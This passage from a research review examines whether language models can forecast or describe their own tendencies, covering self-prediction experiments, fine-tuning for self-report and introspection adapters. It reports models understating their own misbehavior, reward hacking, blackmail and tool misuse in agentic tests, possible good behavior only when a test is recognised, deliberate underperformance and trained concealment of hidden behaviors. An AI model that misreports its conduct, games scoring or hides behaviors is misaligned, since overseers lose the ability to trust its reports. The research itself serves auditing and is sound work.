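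Forecasts from the exact items predicted the forecaster's own behavior only slightly better than other models' behavior, with average correlations of 0.27 and 0.25, an advantage of 0.02. Forecasts about agents in general showed a comparable advantage, even though the question didn't mention a specific model. In the data used to choose the wording, the advantage was concentrated in PropensityBench and capability. On the final test, it was −0.11 for PropensityBench and 0.03 for capability, so the expectation that this pattern would hold was one of the three that failed.

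In a related experiment, six models saw the exact exam items and predicted the accuracy of a named model, which was sometimes the forecaster itself. Forecasts correlated 0.41 with the named model's behavior when a model predicted itself and 0.21 when it predicted another. This apparent self-prediction advantage is large, but when model A predicted model B, its forecasts fit A's own accuracy (0.28) better than B's (0.21). Reading a question apparently led A to work on it, and how hard A found it influenced the forecast regardless of which model A was predicting.

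Binder and colleagues found the same pattern: after they trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B, Llama 70B still predicted itself better than GPT-4o did. Blandfort and Pawar accept that the forecaster uses a kind of private information, but it comes from processing the item and would not help a model describe itself when there is no item to process. When the six models got only a description of each subject and a model's name, they predicted themselves about as well as they predicted others (0.16 for themselves, 0.15 for others). Every other model predicted Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy better than Llama did.

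### The rewording check

The comparison between "you" and "AI agents in general" has a weakness. The original generic-agent question added an introduction and asked about 100 AI agents instead of 100 situations, but its description of the situation still addressed the model as "you." A model could have predicted its own behavior and given that as its answer about agents in general, in which case the answer would have been accurate because of self-knowledge.

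Blandfort and Pawar checked this by rewriting the descriptions in the third person, so that "an AI assistant" answers the exam question and faces the objection. They tested each of the two descriptions with each of the two endings. They used the six smaller models and the data reserved for choosing the wording, so the figures differ slightly from the main results.

| Description | Final question | Correlation, description only | Correlation, exact items |
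|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | How often would you? | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| "You" | How often would AI agents? | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| "An AI assistant" | How often would you? | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| "An AI assistant" | How often would AI assistants? | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Forecasts were as accurate as before when every "you" was removed from the text around the items. In the description-only tests, however, the rewriting lowered the generic-agent question's score from 0.19 to 0.06. The researchers regard the third-person description as a worse prompt. Someone who believes models have self-knowledge could reply that removing "you" also removed the cue for a model to consult itself, but it is hard to see why the exact-item forecasts would then be unaffected.

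Suppose a model yields more often in law than other models do. If it can predict this difference, its forecast for law should be higher when the question is about "you" than when it is about AI agents in general. The researchers subtracted each model's forecast for AI agents in general from its forecast about itself, and correlated the difference with how far its behavior departed from the cross-model mean. The subtraction removed whatever the two forecasts had in common, leaving only the effect of the word "you". The four correlations were between −0.03 and 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

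The word "you" did change the answers. With the original descriptions, 72% of the forecasts about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about agents in general. In the items where the answers changed most, the researchers found that models took "would you" as a request for a policy and replied that they would not behave that way. When asked about agents in general, the same model would estimate a frequency, sometimes by reasoning about how training affects a typical assistant. A reply of "0 out of 100" may therefore describe what the model is supposed to do rather than predict what it would do.

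### The flattering shift

On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for agents in general. The gap averaged 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 points when they saw the exact items. On capability, where a high rate reflects well on a model, they predicted a rate 7 points higher for themselves than for agents in general, so a habit of giving low numbers about themselves can't fully explain the gap.

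The table compares both kinds of forecast with the measured rates. Differences are in percentage points, and a negative number means the forecast was too low. Some differences are off by one because of rounding.

| Evaluation | Error about "you" | Error about agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 | −14 |
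| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Airline rules | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 | +7 |

A flattering forecast is not always less accurate. On reward hacking, which had the largest shift, the models were almost right about themselves on average and far too pessimistic about AI agents. Over all the evaluations, the typical error was about the same size for both questions (25 points about "you" and 27 about agents in general, or 23 and 24 with the exact items). Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about agents in general, with the items included, as the best-calibrated method. This removes most of the average understatement, but an auditor who switched to it should not expect individual forecasts to be more accurate.

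Models understated their misconduct more when the question described it more explicitly. The researchers added a description of how they measured each behavior, which should have helped a model that was merely unsure what they meant. When they described reward hacking as picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. On PropensityBench, five of six models still answered zero for every scenario after reading how the pressure would build up.

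Uniform denial is also common outside these tests. All 25 models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* rejected a description of themselves as deferential and differed only in how strongly.

### Giving a model its own record

A model that can't recall its past behavior might still use a record of it better than an outsider could. Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the others. This raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. However, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst and told which model the record belonged to, reached 0.28 with the same records.

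Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading such records. To control for this, the researchers had six models read one another's records as well as their own, for 36 pairings on each of five evaluations. On average, models forecast their own behavior no better than other models' behavior, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.25 respectively.

This comparison fits the definition of a self-prediction advantage more closely than any other in the study, because the forecaster and the outsider have the same evidence about the same behavior. In practice, if the record contains all the useful information, a developer could get more accurate statements from a model by giving it access to logs of its conduct, even if the model has no special insight into itself.

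### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar found little difference between the larger and smaller models on the four evaluations that don't involve long interactions or agents. The larger models' self-reports had correlations only 0.02 higher, and their forecasts from exact items had a correlation of 0.36, against 0.32 for the smaller models. The larger models' forecasts also fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. By contrast, Lindsey's concept-injection results suggested that more capable models might know themselves better.

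Reasoning improved the exact-item forecasts of two of the three larger models. It also improved their forecasts about agents in general, so it seems to have made them better at working through the items. It had no consistent effect on plain self-reports.

This is weak evidence that size makes no difference. The confidence interval for the gain in self-reports runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so the gain could still be large enough to be useful. Models with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but 12 entries are too few to rule out chance (p ≈ 0.12).

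### Signs of some self-knowledge

Forecasts from the exact items contained a little information about behavior that the cross-model mean lacked. After accounting for that mean, the forecasts had an average partial correlation with behavior of 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). The partial correlation was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation.

This result came mainly from two evaluations. On DiscrimEval the figure was 0.15, and it was positive for nine of the 12 entries. The researchers had predicted a positive result there. It is also one of the evaluations on which models differ most, so self-knowledge could plausibly show up there. On sycophancy the figure was 0.21, but the researchers had not predicted that result, and the highest of nine figures tends to be partly luck.

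The extra information more likely came from reading the items carefully than from self-knowledge, because the question about a generic agent did as well as the question about "you" on DiscrimEval (0.26 for both) and slightly better on sycophancy (0.43 versus 0.37).

For sycophancy, some models' self-assessments were informative but backward. They rated themselves strongest in the subjects where they gave way most. Suppose a model predicts that it will give way in 5% of cases in law, 10% in biology and 20% in history, and the measured rates are 50%, 30% and 10%. Its ranking of the subjects is misleading at face value, but anyone who knew to reverse it would get the correct order.

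Blandfort and Pawar tested this by using some subjects to learn whether a model's answers should be reversed, then applying that rule to other subjects. One question showed a model items from two subjects and asked on which it was more likely to be sycophantic. Applying the rule to its answers raised the correlation on sycophancy from 0.23 to 0.35. Whether the answers needed reversing differed between models, so the rule has to be learned separately for each one.

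This does not establish hidden self-knowledge, because forecasts about AI agents in general also improved, from 0.13 to 0.18, and the procedure slightly lowered the average score across evaluations for nearly all the methods. An auditor would also need measurements of a model's behavior to know whether to read its answers as given or in reverse. Still, the result shows that an average correlation near zero can hide informative answers if some models rank their weaknesses correctly and others rank them in reverse.

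### What the tests could miss

Each correlation is calculated from 7 to 33 conditions. Even if a model's forecasts were unrelated to its behavior, its estimated correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.4 with 7 conditions and 0.18 with 33. The averages vary much less by chance, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry in the tables above.

A more basic limitation is that a correlation can't be calculated when a model's behavior never varies. In nine of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, the model never misbehaved in any condition, so the researchers left these cases out. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5 blackmailed anyone, leaked anything or let anyone die. GPT-5.5 also never used a forbidden tool on PropensityBench. It had correctly forecast that it would do so in 0 of 100 cases, but because the case was left out, this forecast did not count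 in its favor.

That omission matters less than it might seem, because a reader who had only the models' statements could not have told GPT-5.5's true denial of tool misuse from the false ones. Models that did misuse tools issued the same denial, which understated their rate of misuse by 42 points on average.

The zeros might also be misleading. Some of the agentic tests gave the model a conspicuous forbidden tool, and it may have behaved well because it recognized a test. Blandfort and Pawar did not control for this. Recognition could distort the comparison in either direction, because a model's forecast might describe what it would do in real use, while the measured rate describes what it does when it suspects it is being watched.

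Seeing the "exact items" also gives the model less information on the agentic evaluations than on exam questions, because it sees only the start of each interaction. It could poorly forecast how often it would break an airline's rules because a conversation of up to 40 steps is hard to foresee.

The models' tendencies may also be less stable than the model-specific shares suggest. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from the same descriptions and observed each model in them. This is the most expensive of the 15 methods and involves no self-report, yet its rates had a correlation of only 0.14 with those in the original tests. Agentic misalignment was an exception, at 0.56. If observing a model in similar situations predicts so little, its behavior must depend heavily on details, and the model could hardly forecast it from a short description. Missing details cannot explain poor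 forecasts from exact items, however, because the model was given the details.

### Ignorance or misreporting

A model may misreport how often it would lie because it can't predict this or because it withholds an accurate prediction. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways of making disclosure easier, including the list experiment, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model sees a list of behaviors and reports only *how many* it would engage in. If the average count is 1.8 when the list omits the sensitive behavior and 2.1 when the list includes it, the implied rate is 30%, though the model never reports that behavior directly. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, the rates recovered this way had an average correlation of 0.00 with behavior.

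When the researchers rewrote the PropensityBench question in slang and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick went from denying everything to giving nonzero forecasts for nine of 23 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.47. Other models given the same prompt kept denying the behavior or produced noise. A technique that lets a model give a deniable answer also reached a correlation of 0.47 for one model on sycophancy, but the information was in how often the model chose the evasive option.

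These exceptions suggest that at least some models leave out things they could report. The question about which of two situations is riskier also suggests this, since models can answer it without confessing anything, and it did better than plain self-report (0.22 against 0.04). But when models stop denying, they seem to report mostly the same general knowledge that they express when asked about other AI agents. Ignorance of their own peculiarities therefore looks like a larger problem than withholding, although a model that consistently misreported those peculiarities would produce much the same data.

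### Whether models know which model they are

Models also do poorly on direct questions about their identity. In tests posted in December 2026, Variengien found that recent Claude and OpenAI models without their usual instructions could identify neither their version number nor their tier, such as Anthropic's small Haiku or large Opus. He also asked models to estimate their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

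With access to the web and to code, the models revised these estimates only slightly, mostly after working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a later release. This inference is sensible, but an outsider who knew the date could also make it.

Some models do not reliably identify even their own family. *Who do LLMs self identify as* put short questions such as "Who are you?" to 190 models in eight languages, again without instructions. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but each model answered some 320 times, and the typical model was wrong in less than 1% of its answers. Consistent errors are more informative. When versions of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude, perhaps because they had learned from Claude's output.

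A model can know its tendencies without knowing its name, just as a person with amnesia can know that they dislike crowds. But a model that can't tell which version it is can't describe itself by repeating what it has read about that version. If it draws on text about earlier models instead, as Variengien suggests, that would explain why the models in both studies underrated their abilities. Blandfort and Pawar's models underestimated their exam accuracy by 8 points when they had only a description of the subject.

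## Training models to describe their own dispositions

The models in Blandfort and Pawar's main tests had not been trained to predict their own choices, so their poor forecasts leave open whether a model can be trained to describe its own tendencies accurately. Some researchers give a model a known tendency and test whether the model can describe it. Others fine-tune a model on correct descriptions of its own behavior and test whether it can also describe behavior that the training didn't cover.

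### Implanted tendencies

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices that followed a pattern, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, guaranteed one. The training examples never described the pattern. When the researchers later asked a model trained on these risky choices about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking."

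*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. The last column gives the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behavior.

| Trained behavior | Example question | Aware answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
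| Writing code with security flaws | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 82% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | The same kind of question | 68% |

The model may not need to consult anything like a record of its tendencies to give these answers. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), this kind of fine-tuning often amounts to adding one fixed pattern to the network's activity, whatever the prompt. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding such a pattern to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned produced about as many self-aware answers as fine-tuning did. The pattern that makes a model pick the risky lottery may therefore also make it say "risk" when asked to choose between the words "risk" and "safety." That answer would be grounded, because the model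 would answer differently without the pattern, but the question is almost another choice between a risky option and a safe one.

The patterns for risky choices and insecure code were also nearly unrelated. When the researchers removed the part of one pattern that it shared with the other, the models described themselves as accurately as before. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning activates a general ability in models to describe themselves.

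### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A model can easily get a one-word label right this way. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested something harder to guess. The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between two products of the same type. Macbeth, for example, chose between two condos. Each product had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.

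Suppose a character called Macbeth chooses between condos by giving ceiling height a weight of 60 and walkability a weight of −40, with each attribute rated from 0 to 1. A condo rated 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.2 for walkability scores 54 − 8 = 46. One rated 0.3 and 0.8 scores 18 − 32 = −14, so Macbeth chooses the first. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 such choices per character, without showing them the weights. They then inferred the weights each model was using from new choices, and asked it in separate contexts how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

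| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted weights with weights behind new choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with weights behind choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row shows that common sense about condos can't explain the reports, because the original models had the same common sense, yet their reports were nearly useless. The highest correlation found in people on a similar task is about 0.80.

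Training on correct reports also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is the best evidence that training in self-report can improve reports of preferences that were not implanted. But common sense could also explain the improvement, because a model that predicts most people care about a cereal's taste may both choose by taste and report that taste matters.

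The models were also answering as characters. A model can report what Macbeth wants in a condo as it would any other fact about Macbeth, without being able to report its own priorities. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected at all, since training them to choose by certain weights might also have taught them to state those weights.

### Preferences that a model can't yet report

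*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a 2026 follow-up co-written by Plunkett, found that a model can act on a preference well before it can report it. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on the same kind of task and tested the largest, with 32 billion parameters, at two points in training. At the first point, its choices correlated 0.82 with the implanted weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. By the second, those correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had contained a request for a report. Two smaller models learned to choose almost as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

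How well a model reports a preference seems to depend on where the network stores it. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters reported its preferences poorly when training could change all 40 of its layers, and much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suspect that the parts of the network that produce descriptions can use a preference only if it is available early enough in the network.

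They also estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choices and to reports, and compared the two profiles. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, the average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. An auditor could use a measure like this on reports whose content nobody can check. However, the researchers built all the accurate reporters on the later version of the network and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the measure may partly reflect some other difference between the versions.

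### What an outsider could have said

Anyone who read the training examples in the lottery experiment would call the resulting model risk-seeking. The model's answer would therefore fail Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, which requires that a stronger model with the same training data be unable to match it. Lindsey nevertheless reads the result as requiring privileged access. The two views compare the model with different observers. The model answered without the training examples in its prompt, so it had information that an observer who saw only the question lacked, but not necessarily information that someone who had read the examples lacked.

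Plunkett and colleagues compared their models with the versions before fine-tuning, not with a second model that had seen the same choices, which would probably have done well. The 50 choices per character were enough for GPT-4o to acquire weights that correlated 0.84 with the implanted ones, so an outsider who fitted a regression to those choices could probably have beaten the 0.54 correlation of GPT-4o's own reports.

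*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own single computations, such as how an answer depends on parts of the input, did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. This fits what Binder and colleagues found for single answers. It doesn't establish whether models have the same advantage in describing their dispositions, which another model can learn from a record of their behavior.

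### Three kinds of self-prediction training

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on their existing behavior instead of implanting a new one. They used a collection of yes-or-no questions covering 151 categories of behavior, separate from their nine evaluations, and built three training sets from each model's measured answers:

- **Rates:** The model sees several questions of one kind and learns to state in how many of 100 similar ones it would answer yes, such as 83.
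- **Deviations:** The model sees the same sort of examples and learns to state how many more or fewer times it would answer yes than a typical language model, such as −17.
- **Single-answer properties:** The model sees one prompt and learns to state a property of its own next answer, such as the second word. This set has 30,000 examples and follows Binder and colleagues' method.

The test of the rate training used a quantity that differs between models. If a model says yes to "Would you like more power?" 30% of the time and to "Would you turn down more power?" 90% of the time, it expresses a wish for power in 30% of its answers to the first question and 10% of its answers to the second, a gap of 20 points. The gap reflects a habit of saying yes whatever the question. Models' gaps barely correlate with one another, which makes the gap a good test of self-knowledge, though it is a quirk of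 how models answer questionnaires and not a value.

### A moving target

Training a model to describe its behavior can change the behavior. Suppose a model answers yes to 70 of 100 questions, and researchers train it to predict "70." If it then answers yes to only 55, its prediction describes how it behaved before the training. Researchers could retrain it to predict 55, but that might change its behavior again. They would have to keep measuring and retraining until the prediction matched the behavior.

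The table shows the correlations between forecasts and measured gaps in 40 categories left out of training. The last column shows how far training shifted each model's gaps.

| Model | Before training | After training, with new behavior | After training, with old behavior | Shift in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
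| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Three of the four models became much better at predicting their own behavior, and Qwen became somewhat better. Gemma's behavior hardly changed, so its predictions fit both its old and new behavior. Qwen's predictions fit its old behavior better than its new one, which is the problem Blandfort and Pawar warn about.

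The printed figures for Llama, whose behavior changed most, conflict with the paper's text. In the figures, the trained model predicts its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74). But Blandfort and Pawar write that it partly describes how it behaved before training, and that noisy measurements lowered its score for new behavior. Both remarks would make more sense if the two figures were swapped. Training improved Llama's forecasts in either case, but Llama is an example of a model describing its past only if the printed figures are in the wrong order.

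Models also risk learning the right answer without basing it on the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports can cause this. As a remedy, it tested altering the model's internal state during training so that a memorized answer would be wrong. Nobody has an equally simple way to alter a value, but researchers could apply self-report training to several versions of a model that behave differently and require a different report from each.

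### Better at single answers, no better at tendencies

Rate training somewhat improved results on DiscrimEval, which tests whether a model treats people differently by demographic group. The correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41. But training had also made Gemma more like other models, and the correlation between the cross-model mean and Gemma's behavior, which involves no self-report, rose by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma. The same calculation leaves 0.14 for DeepSeek, 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. There are no confidence intervals to show whether these smaller gains are real.

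The improvement did not carry over consistently to other evaluations. On sycophancy, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports fell from −0.11 to −0.34. Training on deviations raised Gemma's gain on DiscrimEval to 0.40 after the same subtraction, but DeepSeek gained nothing on DiscrimEval and improved on sycophancy.

The third training set produced the sharpest contrast. It greatly improved the prediction of single answers and left self-reports of tendencies almost unchanged.

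| Model | Single-answer accuracy | Self-report of tendencies | Forecast from exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored between 38% and 43% on single answers, so Llama went from barely beating that baseline to beating it by 30 points. Its reports of how often it gives way to users or misuses tools would be no more reliable than before, but an auditor who saw only this result might conclude that Llama could now describe itself accurately.

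The last two columns average only a few evaluations, so a small improvement could fail to show up in them. The tendencies also concern different subjects from the training questions, so some of the failure could come from the change of subject rather than the step from single answers to rates.

### A hypothesis and how to test it

Blandfort and Pawar's explanation builds on their suggestion that a forward pass contains a single answer but not a rate of behavior. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a model to read off the answer, which would explain the quick gains. For a rate, the model could only memorize which number goes with which kind of question, and that would not help with other kinds. They present this as an interpretation of their results, not a finding, and propose four tests:

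- Show a model every item from one kind of situation and ask for the overall rate, then ask about each item separately and average the answers. If the model's difficulty is in combining cases, the first method should do worse.
- Have the model write its answer to an item and then turn that answer into a forecast. An improvement would show that it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.
- Test models trained on rates on single answers, and the reverse. The hypothesis predicts almost no benefit in either direction. If both tests used the same subject matter, this would also remove the doubt about the change of subject.
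- Train a simple classifier to predict a model's rates from its internal activity as it answers. Success would mean that the information is present and the model fails to report it.

The experiments with implanted preferences are some evidence against the strongest version of this hypothesis. Macbeth's weight on ceiling height affects many choices, yet the models could report it without any training in self-report. These results may still fit the hypothesis if fine-tuning stored each weight in a compact form that was active whenever the model processed text about Macbeth and condos. How often a model gives in to users may have no such compact form, since it could depend on how hard the question is, how the user argues and many other things. It is not known whether stated values are more like Macbeth's weights or more like the rate of giving in to users, and the answer could differ between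 values.

### How far the skill carries over

Llama's skill at self-prediction did not carry over from one kind of testable question to another, which is a reason not to assume that such skill carries over to choices nobody can test. Training did carry over to new characters in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments, where the form of the question stayed the same. A developer who wants reliable statements about tendencies would therefore do better to train and test on tendencies, and to measure those tendencies again afterward.

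Even a single trait may not be consistent enough for this. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added patterns of activity to four small open models. Patterns drawn from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the models' answers to risk questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change their choices in any of 40 tests with risk games. Patterns drawn from a model's own choices in a game changed its choices in all 16 tests but had little effect on its self-descriptions. They also kept only 7% of their effect when the model played a different risk game. In the lottery experiments, one pattern had changed both choices and self-descriptions, perhaps because those choices already involved risk described in words.

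In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes any of the copies describe its behavior. They tested it on 56 models from another project, each of which had a hidden behavior and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator using the adapter had the behavior among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

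The adapter also produces reports of behaviors that a model doesn't have. It produced descriptions of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that underperform deliberately, and in 15.8% of answers from models that don't. If one model in ten had this behavior, a single such report would raise an auditor's estimate of the probability that a model has it from 10% to only about 19%. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

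Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model in unintended ways, and models that haven't been trained to report these changes do so poorly. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, measured whether each had become safer, riskier or neither in 13 areas, such as fraud, and then asked the models about these changes. The table gives accuracy in areas that the adapters had not seen in training.

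| Method | Qwen3 14B, familiar models | Gemma 3 12B, familiar models | Qwen3 14B, new models | Gemma 3 12B, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 26.7% | 23.2% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 43.7% | 45.0% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier reading internal activity | 64.8% | 64.7% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
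| Best adapter | 66.9% | 61.2% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

For familiar models, the classifier found information about the changes that the models did not report when asked. An auditor would usually face new models in new areas. In that setting, compared with always giving the same answer, the best adapter was only slightly better in one model family and about eight points better in the other.

Values that a model acquired in its original training are probably even harder for it to describe. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reported two hidden behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers added the behaviors after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the underlying model had them from the start. They also applied the adapter to a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. The model reported 16 of its 52 known habits, up from 2 without the adapter.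 It never stated the aim behind them, getting a high score, which resembles a stated value more than the habits do.
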